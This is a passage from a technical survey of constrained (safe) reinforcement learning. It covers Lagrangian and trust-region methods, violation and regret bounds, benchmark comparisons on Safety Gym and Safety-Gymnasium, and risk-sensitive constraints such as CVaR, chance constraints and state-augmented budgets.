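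The usual method raises the penalty for harm when the agent exceeds its budget and lowers it when the agent stays under. In the budget-of-four example, the agent then alternates between always and never taking the risk. Neither policy is right on its own, although the agent can use them in the right proportions. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train one policy that takes the current penalties as an extra input, and keep updating the penalties after training, while the agent acts. The penalties record how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. The researchers prove that, with probability one, every run meets the limits in the long run, and that the average reward is within a small margin of the best, proportional to the step size of the penalty updates. In a simulation with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met the requirements. The theorem concerns long-run averages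 without discounting, so it does not guarantee that every run stays within a discounted budget.

Szepesvári instead recommends changing the policy slowly and the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on the constraint, quickly. Nearly all the papers he reviews do the reverse, and he argues that this keeps the policy swinging between extremes. His recommendation follows from a one-state simulation in which only the slowly changing quantity settled at its correct value. He concedes that he has seen no complete analysis of the method he recommends.

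### When no policy has room to spare

Slater's condition bounds the optimal Lagrange multiplier λ*. Suppose some policy earns reward R₀ and has a cost σ below the budget. Its Lagrangian at λ* is R₀ + λ*σ, which cannot exceed g(λ*), and g(λ*) equals the best reward R when the duality gap is zero. So λ* ≤ (R − R₀)/σ, a bound that grows without limit as σ approaches zero. In the example, the always-safe policy has R₀ = 0 and σ = 4, which gives λ* ≤ 1. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) relies on a bound of the same form.

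With finitely many states and actions, linear programming duality guarantees a zero duality gap and a finite optimal Lagrange multiplier, even if the safest policy uses the whole budget. With continuous actions, a finite optimal multiplier may not exist. Suppose the robot chooses a speed v between 0 and 1, with reward √v and cost 0.4 + v at each step. With γ = 0.9 and a budget of 4, only v = 0 is allowed. But for any multiplier λ above 1/2, the penalised reward √v − λv is largest at v = 1/(4λ²), which is above zero. The robot therefore exceeds the budget at every finite λ, though by less as λ grows. A budget of zero creates the same difficulty whenever costs cannot be negative. If no policy fits the budget, an algorithm that raises λ after every violation will raise it forever.

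### The view from a later state

In an ordinary MDP, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it can reach. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, and it lets one work out a policy state by state. The principle can fail under an average budget. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that the only optimal policy of a constrained problem may violate it.

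Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, set out Haviv's example. The long-run frequency of bad states may be at most 0.125 on average. The agent has a one-half probability of entering a region where it earns nothing and 20 per cent of its steps are bad. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where action a leads to a reward of 10 per step and action b leads to a reward of 20 per step with 10 per cent bad steps. Choosing b gives an average of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which is over the limit, so the agent must choose a. Yet an agent that started at y could choose b, since 0.1 is below 0.125. The first agent gives up half the reward available at y because it could have entered the other region, even though it did not.

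In discounted problems, too, the best way to act in a state can depend on how likely the robot was to start somewhere else. In a two-state example from Szepesvári, the best probability of staying in the left state is 0 if the robot starts there half the time, 0.75 if it starts there 80 per cent of the time, and 1 if it always starts there.

One reply is that the policy at y is still optimal, but for a different problem, and Chong and colleagues prove that it is the best policy under a residual limit. In Haviv's example, half the runs have a frequency of 0.2, so the other half may have at most 0.05 if the average is to be no more than 0.125. A planner who knows the probabilities can compute such allowances in advance and divide the budget among the possible next states. Dynamic programming, the state-by-state method, can then be used again, and Piunovskiy and Mao construct optimal strategies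 with it in *Constrained Markovian decision processes* (2000).

Chong and colleagues are not fully satisfied with their own reply, and a second example shows why. A person wants to be broke at most 30 per cent of the time on average, and has a 1 per cent chance of winning a lottery. Without a win, the prudent choice leaves the person broke 20 per cent of the time. The residual limit after a win is then 0.3 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.2. A frequency cannot exceed 1, so the limit no longer constrains the winner, who may squander everything. Wins are too rare for this to push the average above 30 per cent.

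Haviv's remedy is to impose the limit on every run, which restores Bellman's principle. But no policy in his example then qualifies, because half the runs end in the region with 20 per cent bad steps. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what the agent controls, here the two regions it can choose between at y, which allows it to take b. Chow and Pavone replace the expected cost with risk measures designed to stay consistent as a run unfolds. Gan and Mandal limit future cost after every history, which also removes the averaging over branches.

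Whether action a is a mistake depends on what the budget is for. Suppose an operator runs a thousand robots under a site-wide limit on dust. If half of them are in a dirty hall, the others should run cleaner to compensate, and a is correct. Chong and colleagues' remedy would put that site at 0.15, above its limit. If the budget is instead meant to protect each robot's motors, a clean robot gains nothing from compensating for a dirty one, and b is correct. Expected cost suits harms that add up across runs, such as emissions or wear on a fleet, much better than harms to a particular person or machine.

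### Learning while staying within the budget

So far the transition probabilities have been known. A learner has to discover them by acting, and may exceed the budget while doing so. The sharpest results are for finite problems with K episodes of H steps each and no discounting. The learner's regret is the total reward it loses compared with following the best policy within the budget in every episode. If regret grows like √K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, although four times as many episodes can double the total regret.

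The total violation over many episodes depends on whether underspending in one episode can cancel overspending in another. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each risky step costs 1, and the budget is 4 per episode. A learner that takes the risk at every step in two episodes out of five, and never in the other three, overspends by 6 twice and underspends by 4 three times. Its total violation over the five episodes is zero if cancelling is allowed and 12 if it is not. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* that algorithms whose guarantees allow cancelling do oscillate in this way in practice.

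In the table, a strictly safe policy is one whose expected cost is below the budget, and the slack is the difference.

| Algorithm | Required knowledge about safety | Total violation over K episodes | Regret grows like |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP, by Efroni and colleagues (2020) | None | At most of order √K, without cancelling | √K |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | The cost of some strictly safe policy, but not the policy | Below a bound that does not depend on K, with cancelling | √K / slack |
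| OptPess-LP | A strictly safe policy and its cost | Zero, with high probability | √K / slack |
| DOPE+ | A strictly safe policy and its cost | Zero, with high probability | √K / slack, with smaller factors |

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced both OptPess algorithms. OptPess-LP begins by repeating the known safe policy. It uses the data to estimate probabilities, rewards and costs, with error margins that shrink as visits accumulate. It then adds a margin to every estimated cost to keep the learner safe, and another to every estimated reward to encourage actions it has rarely tried. Once the inflated cost of the safe policy falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget, the algorithm solves a linear program in each episode to find the policy with the highest inflated reward among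 those whose inflated cost is within the budget.

OptPess-PrimalDual assumes the learner knows the cost of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. It tightens the budget by an amount that shrinks each episode, so that later underspending can offset early overspending. The bound on its total violation is independent of the number of episodes K but very large, of order H⁵S³A / slack² for H steps, S states and A actions, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten steps, 20 states, four actions and a slack of 2, that is 800 million. A ten-step episode can exceed the budget by at most 10, so the bound is uninformative for the first 80 million episodes.

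DOPE+, from Yu and colleagues, uses narrower error margins than its predecessors, and its regret bound is of order H^2.5 · S · √(AK) / slack. No algorithm can do better than order H^1.5 · √(SAK), because that limit already applies without constraints. When the slack is a fixed fraction of H, the two bounds differ only by a factor of √S. The regret bound is divided by the slack because DOPE+ must never exceed the budget during training. If the safe policy comes twice as close to the budget, the bound doubles.

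The assumption that a safe policy is already known is easy to meet for a robot that can stand still but hard for a car in moving traffic. In these theorems, "zero violation" means only that the expected cost of the policy chosen in each episode is within the budget. A learner could meet that condition by using the coin-toss policy in every episode, even though four in ten runs of that policy cost 10, against a budget of 4.

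## Learning under an average budget with neural networks

The learning algorithms with proven limits on how far they exceed the budget keep separate estimates for every state and action. A robot that sees through a camera has far too many states for that. Its policy is instead a neural network with parameters θ, which takes in what the robot observes and outputs a probability for each action. Training changes θ in many small steps, each based on a limited batch of recorded runs. The guarantees are weaker here, and only experiments can show whether a method stays within its budget in practice.

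Write J_r(π) and J_c(π) for the expected discounted reward and cost of a policy π. Most of the methods use the advantage A_c(s, a), which is the extra discounted cost that follows on average if the robot takes action a in state s and only then returns to π. Sham Kakade and John Langford showed in 2002 that, for any other policy π′,

J_c(π′) − J_c(π) = E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where the average runs over the states and actions that π′ visits, weighted by its occupancy measure. The same identity holds for reward, with A_r in place of A_c. The recorded runs come from the old policy π, however, so an algorithm has to average over the states that π visits instead. That is accurate only while the two policies stay close. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular training method, keeps them close by clipping. It weights each recorded action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one,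 and gives no further credit once a favourable change takes that ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2.

### Adjusting the price of harm

PPO-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier λ to PPO. After each batch of runs it makes two updates:

- Policy: take PPO steps that increase the average of A_r(s, a) − λA_c(s, a).
- Price: λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_c − d)).

Here Ĵ_c is the measured cost and η is a step size. Many implementations divide the combined advantage by 1 + λ so that a large λ does not cause very large policy updates.

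Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), which Chen Tessler, Daniel Mankowitz and Shie Mannor published in 2018, trains a single value estimate on the penalised reward r − λc. The value estimate changes fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, which is the order Szepesvári argues against. Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy within the budget, provided every local minimum of the discounted cost is within the budget. The theorem does not cover the policies the robot uses during training.

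In practice, the cost tends to swing above and below the budget. The Lagrange multiplier is a running total of past excesses over the budget, so it reacts late. Suppose the cost falls steadily from 45 to a budget of 25 over 20 updates. The average excess is about 10, so with η = 0.01 the multiplier rises by about 2. It peaks just as the cost reaches 25, when the pressure to reduce the cost should ease. The cost keeps falling, and the multiplier starts to drop only once the cost is below the budget.

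A simple model shows why the swings need not die out. Let x be the excess cost, and suppose that a multiplier λ above its correct value λ* lowers the cost at a rate k(λ − λ*). Then dx/dt = −k(λ − λ*) and dλ/dt = ηx, so d²x/dt² = −kηx. This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring, which swings without slowing down. A larger learning rate η makes the swings faster but doesn't damp them.

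Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, suggest a second cause. An algorithm that spends most of its training outside the budget has little data from inside it, so its reward estimates there may be wrong. They expect this to be worse for off-policy methods, which reuse old data stored in a replay buffer.

Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel proposed a remedy from control engineering in 2020, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. The price becomes

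λ = max(0, K_P · current excess + K_I · total past excess + K_D · latest rise in cost).

PPO-Lagrangian uses only the middle term. The first term adds −kK_P · dx/dt to the right-hand side of the spring model, which acts as friction. The third term responds as soon as the cost starts to rise, even if the cost is still within the budget. The designer has three gains to tune instead of one step size.

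*CSPO* also adds a term to the Lagrange multiplier, but only while the policy is over budget. The term is αg/‖∇g‖², where g is the current excess, ∇g is its gradient with respect to θ, and α is between 0 and 1. The shortest way back to the budget has length of about g/‖∇g‖, so a small step is enough where the gradient is steep, and a large one would overshoot. In tests, a simulated humanoid returned to the budget after 2.3 epochs (rounds of training) on average where the gradient was shallow and 6.2 where it was steep. *CSPO* is proven to converge, but only to an approximate stationary point, where small changes to θ bring no further gain but the policy can still be poor. The bound on the number of updates grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the tolerance ε multiplies it by 64.

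### Steps that aim to stay within the budget

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep every intermediate policy within the budget. Let Δ be the change in θ, g_r and g_c the gradients of reward and cost, and H a matrix that measures how much a change in θ alters the action probabilities. At each step CPO solves

maximise g_r·Δ  subject to  J_c(π) + g_c·Δ ≤ d  and  ½ Δ·HΔ ≤ δ.

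The second condition defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the estimates to hold. If no policy in that region appears to meet the budget, CPO ignores reward for that step and reduces cost as much as it can.

CPO has a guarantee for each step, at least when it solves the exact version of this problem. The next policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²,

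where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. Even if ε is only 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 140, although a cost of 1 on every step forever would add up to just 100. With realistic numbers, then, the guarantee rules out nothing. The practical algorithm also replaces the true cost by a linear estimate from samples, which adds errors that the bound leaves out.

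Projection-based CPO (PCPO), from 2020, first improves the reward inside the trust region, ignoring cost, and then moves to the nearest parameters that satisfy the linearised budget. This projection removes the need for a separate recovery rule, but it can undo much of the reward gain. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that projection methods often fail to guarantee an optimal policy.

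FOCOPS, also from 2020, avoids the matrix H. For a given price λ, the best nearby policy has a simple form if one ignores the limits of the network:

new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × exp((A_r(s, a) − λA_c(s, a)) / β).

If one action's penalised advantage is β higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's is thus multiplied by about 2.7. FOCOPS trains the network to imitate this ideal policy and updates λ according to how far the measured cost exceeds the budget. This saves computation, but λ still adjusts late.

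C-TRPO, from 2025, reshapes the trust region by adding a barrier, so that in theory the region contains only policies within the budget.

### Switching, barriers and penalties on the excess

CRPO, which Tengyu Xu, Yingbin Liang and Guanghui Lan published in 2021, does not use a Lagrange multiplier. It estimates the current policy's cost before each update. If the estimate is at most the budget d plus a small tolerance, it takes a step to increase reward. Otherwise, it takes a step to reduce cost. For finite problems with a suitable policy class, both the loss of reward and the excess cost shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T updates. This guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from those at which the algorithm chose a reward step, not necessarily to the last policy.

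In the budget-of-four example, the robot takes a risky action with probability p, and the expected discounted reward and cost are both 10p. If each CRPO step changes p by 0.02 and the tolerance is zero, p ends up alternating between 0.40 and 0.42, and the cost between 4 and 4.2. With a neural network, however, a reward step can undo the previous cost step in ways that are harder to predict. A later variant, PCRPO, adjusts the reward and cost gradients when they conflict.

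Penalty methods make a single change to the fixed penalty that fails in this example: they charge only for cost above the budget. P3O, from 2022, maximises a local estimate of

J_r(π) − κ · max(0, J_c(π) − d).

Let κ = 1.5. Below p = 0.4, raising p by 0.1 adds 1 to the reward and incurs no penalty. Above it, the same change adds 1 to the reward but incurs a penalty of 1.5, so the maximum is exactly at p = 0.4. This works whenever κ exceeds the optimal multiplier λ*, which is 1 here. A designer rarely knows λ*, and it can be very large when no policy is far below the budget. *CSPO* points out that setting κ very high to be sure amplifies errors in the estimated gradient.

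IPO (2020) instead adds a barrier term, (1/t) · log(d − J_c(π)), to the reward. This term falls without limit as the cost approaches the budget. In the example, the best policy then has a cost of 4 − 1/t, or 3.95 for t = 20, so it always stays slightly below the budget. The starting policy must also have a cost below the budget, because the logarithm is undefined otherwise.

Hazra and colleagues criticise both methods for penalising the agent only after it breaks the limit, but this is not true of IPO, whose barrier acts entirely inside the budget. Their method, IP3O, rewards the agent for staying below the limit and turns this reward smoothly into a penalty above it. Below the budget, the penalty term is ηα(exp(x/α) − 1), where x is the cost minus the budget (negative here), α caps the bonus and η is the penalty weight. They state that IP3O reaches the constrained optimum whenever η is at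 least λ*. But in the example with a budget of four, with η = 1.5 and α = 1, the best policy under IP3O's objective has a cost of only 4 − ln 1.5 ≈ 3.59, because the bonus for staying this far below the budget outweighs the reward lost. Their second theorem does allow for an error of this kind.

### Recorded data and learned models

Offline methods learn from a fixed set of recorded runs, so training causes no further harm. The simplest imitate only the runs with low cost. Others add a Lagrange multiplier to standard offline algorithms. COptiDICE works with occupancy measures, much as the linear program does. Other methods train a sequence model to predict actions from the history and targets for the remaining reward and cost. The user can then lower the cost target without retraining.

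Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such requests can fail. The training treats both targets as values to match, although the cost target is meant as a ceiling and the reward should be as high as possible. The data may also contain few runs that combine high reward with low cost. Their bound on the mismatch is proportional to 1/α_F + 2, where α_F is the share of runs that hit the requested combination, so the bound is about 25 times larger when 1 per cent of runs hit it than when half do. Their method, RCDT, adds a cost penalty whose weight adjusts during training, and gives more weight to runs that balance reward and cost well.

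Model-based methods learn a model of how the robot moves and test policies in it before running them on the robot. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) sample many possible models of the dynamics and accept a policy only if its expected cost stays below a slightly reduced budget in all of them. Under their assumptions, every policy used during training keeps its expected undiscounted cost per episode within the budget, with high probability. The assumptions include a known limit on how wrong the initial model is, and a policy that is safe for every model within that limit.

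The reduction in the budget is ζ√n · T²C/σ for T steps, n state variables, costs up to C, noise of size σ, and at least one sampled model within ζ of the truth. With T = 100, n = 4, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, a sampled model must be within 0.000005 of the truth to keep the reduction to 1 or less. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this can require many samples, and report that far fewer are enough in practice. They also tested a version that uses an ensemble of neural networks, which the theorem does not cover. On a fast remote-controlled car, starting from recorded drives, this version improved on the initial policy and kept collision costs within the limit in three repetitions.

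### The standard test tasks

Researchers compare most of these methods on the same simulated tasks. Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, combines three robots (a simple point robot, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged machine) with three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing the right button and pushing a box. Each combination has two versions with hazards, one harder than the other, which makes 18 environments. A third version has no constraints and is used to check whether an agent can learn the task at all. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route.

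In the 2019 experiments, each episode lasted 1,000 steps and the limit was an average cost of 25 per episode. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, this limit allows an average of 2.5 per cent of steps to be unsafe. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the final policy's reward, its average cost, and the average cost per step over all of training. The last measure matters most for a robot that learns in the real world.

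In 2023 Jiaming Ji and colleagues released Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, and OmniSafe, a library with common implementations of the algorithms. Safety-Gymnasium adds locomotion tasks, in which a simulated animal or humanoid earns reward for running forward and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. *GUARD* (2023) is another benchmark built on Safety Gym.

These costs depend on the current position or speed and add up, so the benchmarks test the kind of requirement that a cost budget expresses best.

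### What the comparisons found

In the first large comparison, Ray and colleagues were surprised to find that CPO performed poorly next to simpler Lagrangian versions of PPO and of TRPO, the trust-region algorithm that CPO extends. They note that CPO calculates its penalty coefficient from scratch at every update, which may explain the result. If CPO underestimates the cost by the same amount each time, nothing corrects the error, whereas a Lagrange multiplier keeps rising until the measured cost falls.

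*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in two Safety Gym tasks that limited dangerous actions to 10 per cent of the total. In the car's goal task, 16.7 per cent of CPO's actions were dangerous, compared with 12.3 per cent for TRPO-Lagrangian and 9.8 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian. CPO also earned the most reward, which is unsurprising for a method that exceeds the limit.

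By 2026, results were more mixed. *CSPO* compares 12 methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, using five training runs per method. The table shows six of the methods. EPO is a penalty method that uses a separate network to set the penalty.

| Method | Tasks with average cost above 25 | Reward, point robot to goal | Reward, car to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CSPO* | 0 of 9 | 23.8 | 27.1 |
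| EPO | 1 of 9 | 20.2 | 25.1 |
| C-TRPO | 3 of 9 | 19.3 | 23.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 of 9 | 21.8 | 27.7 |
| PPO with PID control | 4 of 9 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| IPO | 8 of 9 | 23.4 | 27.4 |

IPO, whose barrier should keep it inside the budget, exceeded the limit most often. C-TRPO exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks, with an average cost of 34.8 on one of them. Some of the other excesses were tiny, such as PPO with PID control's average of 25.1 on the point robot's goal task, with an uncertainty of 3.7. If a method's average cost settles exactly at the limit, measurements will put it slightly above about half the time, so counting every excess as a failure favours methods that leave a margin.

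*CSPO* also evaluates its own method, and it uses a different α for locomotion than for navigation. It claims consistently the best returns on locomotion, but on the simulated cheetah FOCOPS earned 2,871 at a cost of 20.3, while *CSPO* earned 2,008. It counts violations only after the first 30 per cent of training, which leaves out the phase when an untrained agent is likely to do the most harm.

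Liu and colleagues tested off-policy methods, with 500 evaluation episodes for each method and task. Whenever the policy seems to be over budget, their method, SGPC, searches for a slightly different action with a lower predicted cost and trains the policy towards it. They added SGPC to two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, and compared it with Lagrangian and PID versions of both and with CVPO, a trust-region method. Four tasks have results at all three cost limits. The table shows how often the average cost exceeded the limit.

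| Limit | Lagrangian and PID methods | CVPO | SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
| 15 | 9 of 16 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
| 5 | 12 of 16 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 8 |

Tighter limits are harder to meet, but the results are also erratic. On the hopper, a one-legged robot, TD3-Lagrangian averaged a cost of 7 under a limit of 15 and 390 under a limit of 5. SGPC met every limit but usually stayed far below it. Its extra multiplier can only rise, which probably dampens the swings and leaves budget unused. In the point robot's button task with a limit of 25, the SAC version of SGPC had a cost of 14.4 and a reward of 29.4, while SAC with PID control had a cost of 22.0 and a reward of 33.2.

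The same algorithm can produce quite different results from one paper to the next. On the point robot's goal task, CPO has a reward of 22.6 and a cost of 26.9 in *CSPO*, but a reward of 7.1 and a cost of 19.4 after three million steps in the SGPC experiments. Liu and colleagues note that on-policy methods such as CPO may need more steps to stabilise. PID control earns very little reward in *CSPO*'s navigation tests but does well in SGPC's, which suggests that the difference comes more from the implementation or settings than from the method itself.

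### Discounted costs and episode scores

All these tables report undiscounted cost per episode, while the formal problem limits discounted cost, and the two can differ greatly. For example, a limit of 25 on the discounted cost, with γ_c = 0.99, would allow an unsafe action on a quarter of all steps, or about 250 per episode.

If costs arrive evenly over an episode of N steps, at a fixed rate per step, one can convert the limit with a geometric sum:

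d = rate × (1 − γ_c^N) / (1 − γ_c).

Ma and colleagues convert their limit of 10 per cent dangerous actions into a discounted limit of 10. This formula gives the same value for long episodes at γ_c = 0.99. For a limit of 25 costs in 1,000 steps, it gives 2.5.

Costs rarely arrive evenly. A warehouse robot may cross a clean hall first and a dusty one last. The next table shows the same 25 costs at different times, with γ_c = 0.99. The middle column is the discounted cost from the start of the episode, which the constrained problem limits. The last column is the discounted future cost averaged over all states in the episode.

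| When the 25 costs occur | From the start | Average over all states |
|---|---|---|
| In the first 25 steps | 22.2 | 0.3 |
| Evenly over 1,000 steps | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Evenly over the last 100 steps | 0.002 | 2.5 |

A discounted cost measured from the start gives almost no weight to late harm. A robot could behave safely for 367 steps and unsafely for the remaining 633 and still meet a discounted limit of 2.5. The last column matters because off-policy methods often average over states from the replay buffer, as Liu and colleagues do when they update the multiplier. This average counts late costs almost fully but gives little weight to a burst of harm at the very beginning. In effect, these methods impose a different constraint from the one in their problem statement.

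PPO-Lagrangian usually combines undiscounted and discounted costs. In the Safety Gym and OmniSafe implementations, λ is updated from the undiscounted cost per episode, while the advantages that steer the policy come from discounted costs. λ therefore keeps rising until the cost per episode meets the limit, but the policy gets little information about which early choice caused a late harm. Suppose the robot picks a corridor at the first step, and one corridor leads to 30 dusty steps from step 500 onwards. At γ_c = 0.99, those 30 units of cost count for only 0.17 when the robot makes its choice. RCPO's proof excludes the worst case by assuming that minimising discounted cost always leads to a policy within the real limit.

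### Within the budget and still unsafe

When TD3-Lagrangian averages a cost of 390 against a limit of 5, it has failed to solve the problem it was given. A better update rule, more data or more carefully chosen settings may help. They do not help when the policy meets its budget and the designer is still unhappy with it, because the budget then does not express what the designer wants.

The experiments of Ma and colleagues show both kinds of failure. In the car's goal task, CPO averaged 16.7 per cent dangerous actions, over the limit of 10 per cent. PPO-Lagrangian's average of 9.8 per cent was within the limit, yet 47 of 100 test episodes with the trained networks exceeded it. PPO-Lagrangian therefore succeeded if the designer wanted to limit the average, but not if the limit was meant for each episode. Training it more accurately towards the same average would not fix the per-episode failures.

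A lower average cost makes high-cost episodes rarer but does not rule them out. In the point robot's goal task, the SAC version of SGPC had an average cost of 12.6, about half its budget of 25, with a standard deviation of 16.7. Some episodes must have cost more than 25, because costs between 0 and 25 with that average cannot have such a large standard deviation.

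## A budget that every run must keep

A policy with a cost of 10 on every run has the same average cost as one with a cost of 0 on 99 per cent of runs and 1,000 on the other 1 per cent, so a limit on the average cannot distinguish between them. If the cost is grams of dust in a robot's motors, the first policy wears every robot slightly, while the second ruins one robot in a hundred.

Trained agents do tend to have uneven costs across episodes. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained an agent on Safety-Gymnasium's car goal task with a limit on average cost. Its mean cost ended slightly below the budget, but single episodes often exceeded it, sometimes reaching more than twice the budget.

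### The average of the worst runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share δ of runs, does separate the two policies. With δ = 0.01, a limit of 10 allows the first and forbids the second, whose CVaR is 1,000. The choice of δ matters a lot, since with δ = 0.05 the second policy's CVaR drops to 200, because four-fifths of the runs in that worst 5 per cent cost nothing.

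A budget d on the average cost limits CVaR, but only to d/δ. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) gives a bound of this form. For d = 10 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 1,000, which equals the second policy's CVaR.

To work with CVaR, many algorithms use the formula

CVaR = min over η of { η + E[max(0, C − η)] / δ },

where C is the total cost of a run. For a fixed η this is an ordinary average, and the best η is the cost that separates the worst share δ from the rest.

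SL-SAC, an algorithm by Keswani and colleagues, learns to predict the whole distribution of future cost and penalises the policy for the predicted CVaR. It raises the Lagrange multiplier when the average cost of the worst recent episodes exceeds the limit. SL-SAC had the lowest cost in seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On the ant, it achieved a reward of 3,104 at a cost of 3.6, under a limit of 25. TD3 with PID control had the next-highest reward, 2,948, at a cost of 40.5. However, these costs are averages, so they do not show how bad the worst episodes were. SL-SAC also trains its reward estimates differently, which may explain part of the gain.

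### How often a run exceeds the budget

A chance constraint requires that a run's cost C exceed the budget d with probability at most δ: P(C > d) ≤ δ. With d = 10 and δ = 0.01, it allows the policy that costs 1,000 on 1 per cent of runs, and would allow it even if those runs cost a million. A CVaR limit with the same d and δ is stricter. It requires the worst share δ of runs to cost at most d on average, which is impossible if more than a share δ of runs cost over d. The chance constraint suits harms that get no worse once the budget is used up, such as a flat battery.

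Learning is hard when δ is small. With δ = 0.02, a batch of 100 runs contains about two that exceed the budget, and the standard error of the estimated probability is about 70 per cent of its true value. An estimate of CVaR from the same batch also uses about two runs.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead use the mean μ and variance σ² of the cost, to which every run contributes. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any k > 0,

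P(C ≥ μ + k) ≤ σ² / (σ² + k²).

The proof uses the fact that a run with C ≥ μ + k has (C − μ + u)² ≥ (k + u)² for any u ≥ 0. The average of (C − μ + u)² over all runs is σ² + u², so the share of runs with C ≥ μ + k is at most (σ² + u²)/(k + u)². Setting u = σ²/k minimizes this bound and gives the inequality.

With k = d − μ, the bound is at most δ when

μ + σ√(1/δ − 1) ≤ d.

For δ = 0.02 the square root is exactly 7, so the mean must lie at least seven standard deviations below the budget. No rule based only on the mean and variance can be looser and still hold for every distribution. Every policy that meets this rule also meets the CVaR limit and the chance constraint with the same d and δ. But the rule can reject a policy that never exceeds the budget. Suppose the budget is 10, half the runs cost 0 and half cost 10. The mean and the standard deviation are both 5, so the left side is 5 +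 7 × 5 = 40, and the rule rejects the policy.

Tangri and Calliess's algorithm, Canary, builds the rule into the trust-region steps of CPO. CPO needs quantities that add up over steps. The variance depends on C², which can be written as such a sum when costs are not discounted, because a cost c raises the square of the running total y by c² + 2yc. For example, costs of 1 and then 2 contribute 1 and 8, which add up to 9 = 3². Since each contribution depends on y, Canary adds the running total to the state.

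They tested Canary with δ = 0.02 on an ant with a battery budget, a point robot among hazards and a frozen lake with icy tiles, training each method 30 times. The table shows how often episodes exceeded the budget in the second half of training, the share of the 30 trainings in which this rate was at or below 2 per cent, and the reward. CPO here limits the average of an indicator that is 1 when an episode exceeds the budget, and CVaR-CPO limits CVaR.

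| Task | Method | Episodes over budget | Trainings within 2% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| Ant | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| Ant | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| Point robot | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| Point robot | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| Point robot | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Frozen lake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| Frozen lake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
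| Frozen lake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary went over budget least often on every task, but this reduced its reward. On the ant, its failure rate was only a tenth of the allowed limit, and it earned less than half as much reward as CPO. On the point robot, CVaR-CPO was equally reliable and earned more, though its reward varied widely between training runs.

Canary's guarantee explains less of its success than one might expect. On the ant and the point robot, none of the 30 trainings ended up satisfying the Cantelli rule. The budget typically lay 6.1 standard deviations above the mean for the ant and 5.0 for the point robot, short of the required 7. The failure rate stayed low because the inequality is so loose. Replacing the inequality with a normal distribution would still be a mistake, because for the ant, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives a failure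 rate near one in a billion, about one two-millionth of the measured rate.

### Putting the remaining budget in the state

The strictest requirement is that the discounted cost stays within d almost surely. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) pursues this by giving the robot its remaining budget, here called z. This budget starts at d and follows the same update that Wachi and colleagues use to compare constraints, z′ = (z − c) / γ_c. A run stays within budget exactly when z never becomes negative.

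Here is a short run with d = 3 and γ_c = 0.9.

| Step | z before | Cost | z after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 2.22 | 0 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 2.47 | 2 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1 | −0.53 |

The robot exceeds its budget at step 3, when its discounted cost reaches 1 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 × 1 ≈ 3.35. Seven cost-free steps just before that last cost would have raised z from 0.52 to 1.09, enough to keep the robot within budget.

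Sauté RL keeps the original reward while z ≥ 0 and replaces it with a fixed penalty, −n, on every step after z turns negative. The next z depends only on the current z, state and action, so the pair (s, z) is the state of an ordinary MDP without constraints. The Bellman equation therefore holds, and any standard algorithm can train the policy. In practice, Sauté RL is a small wrapper around the simulator.

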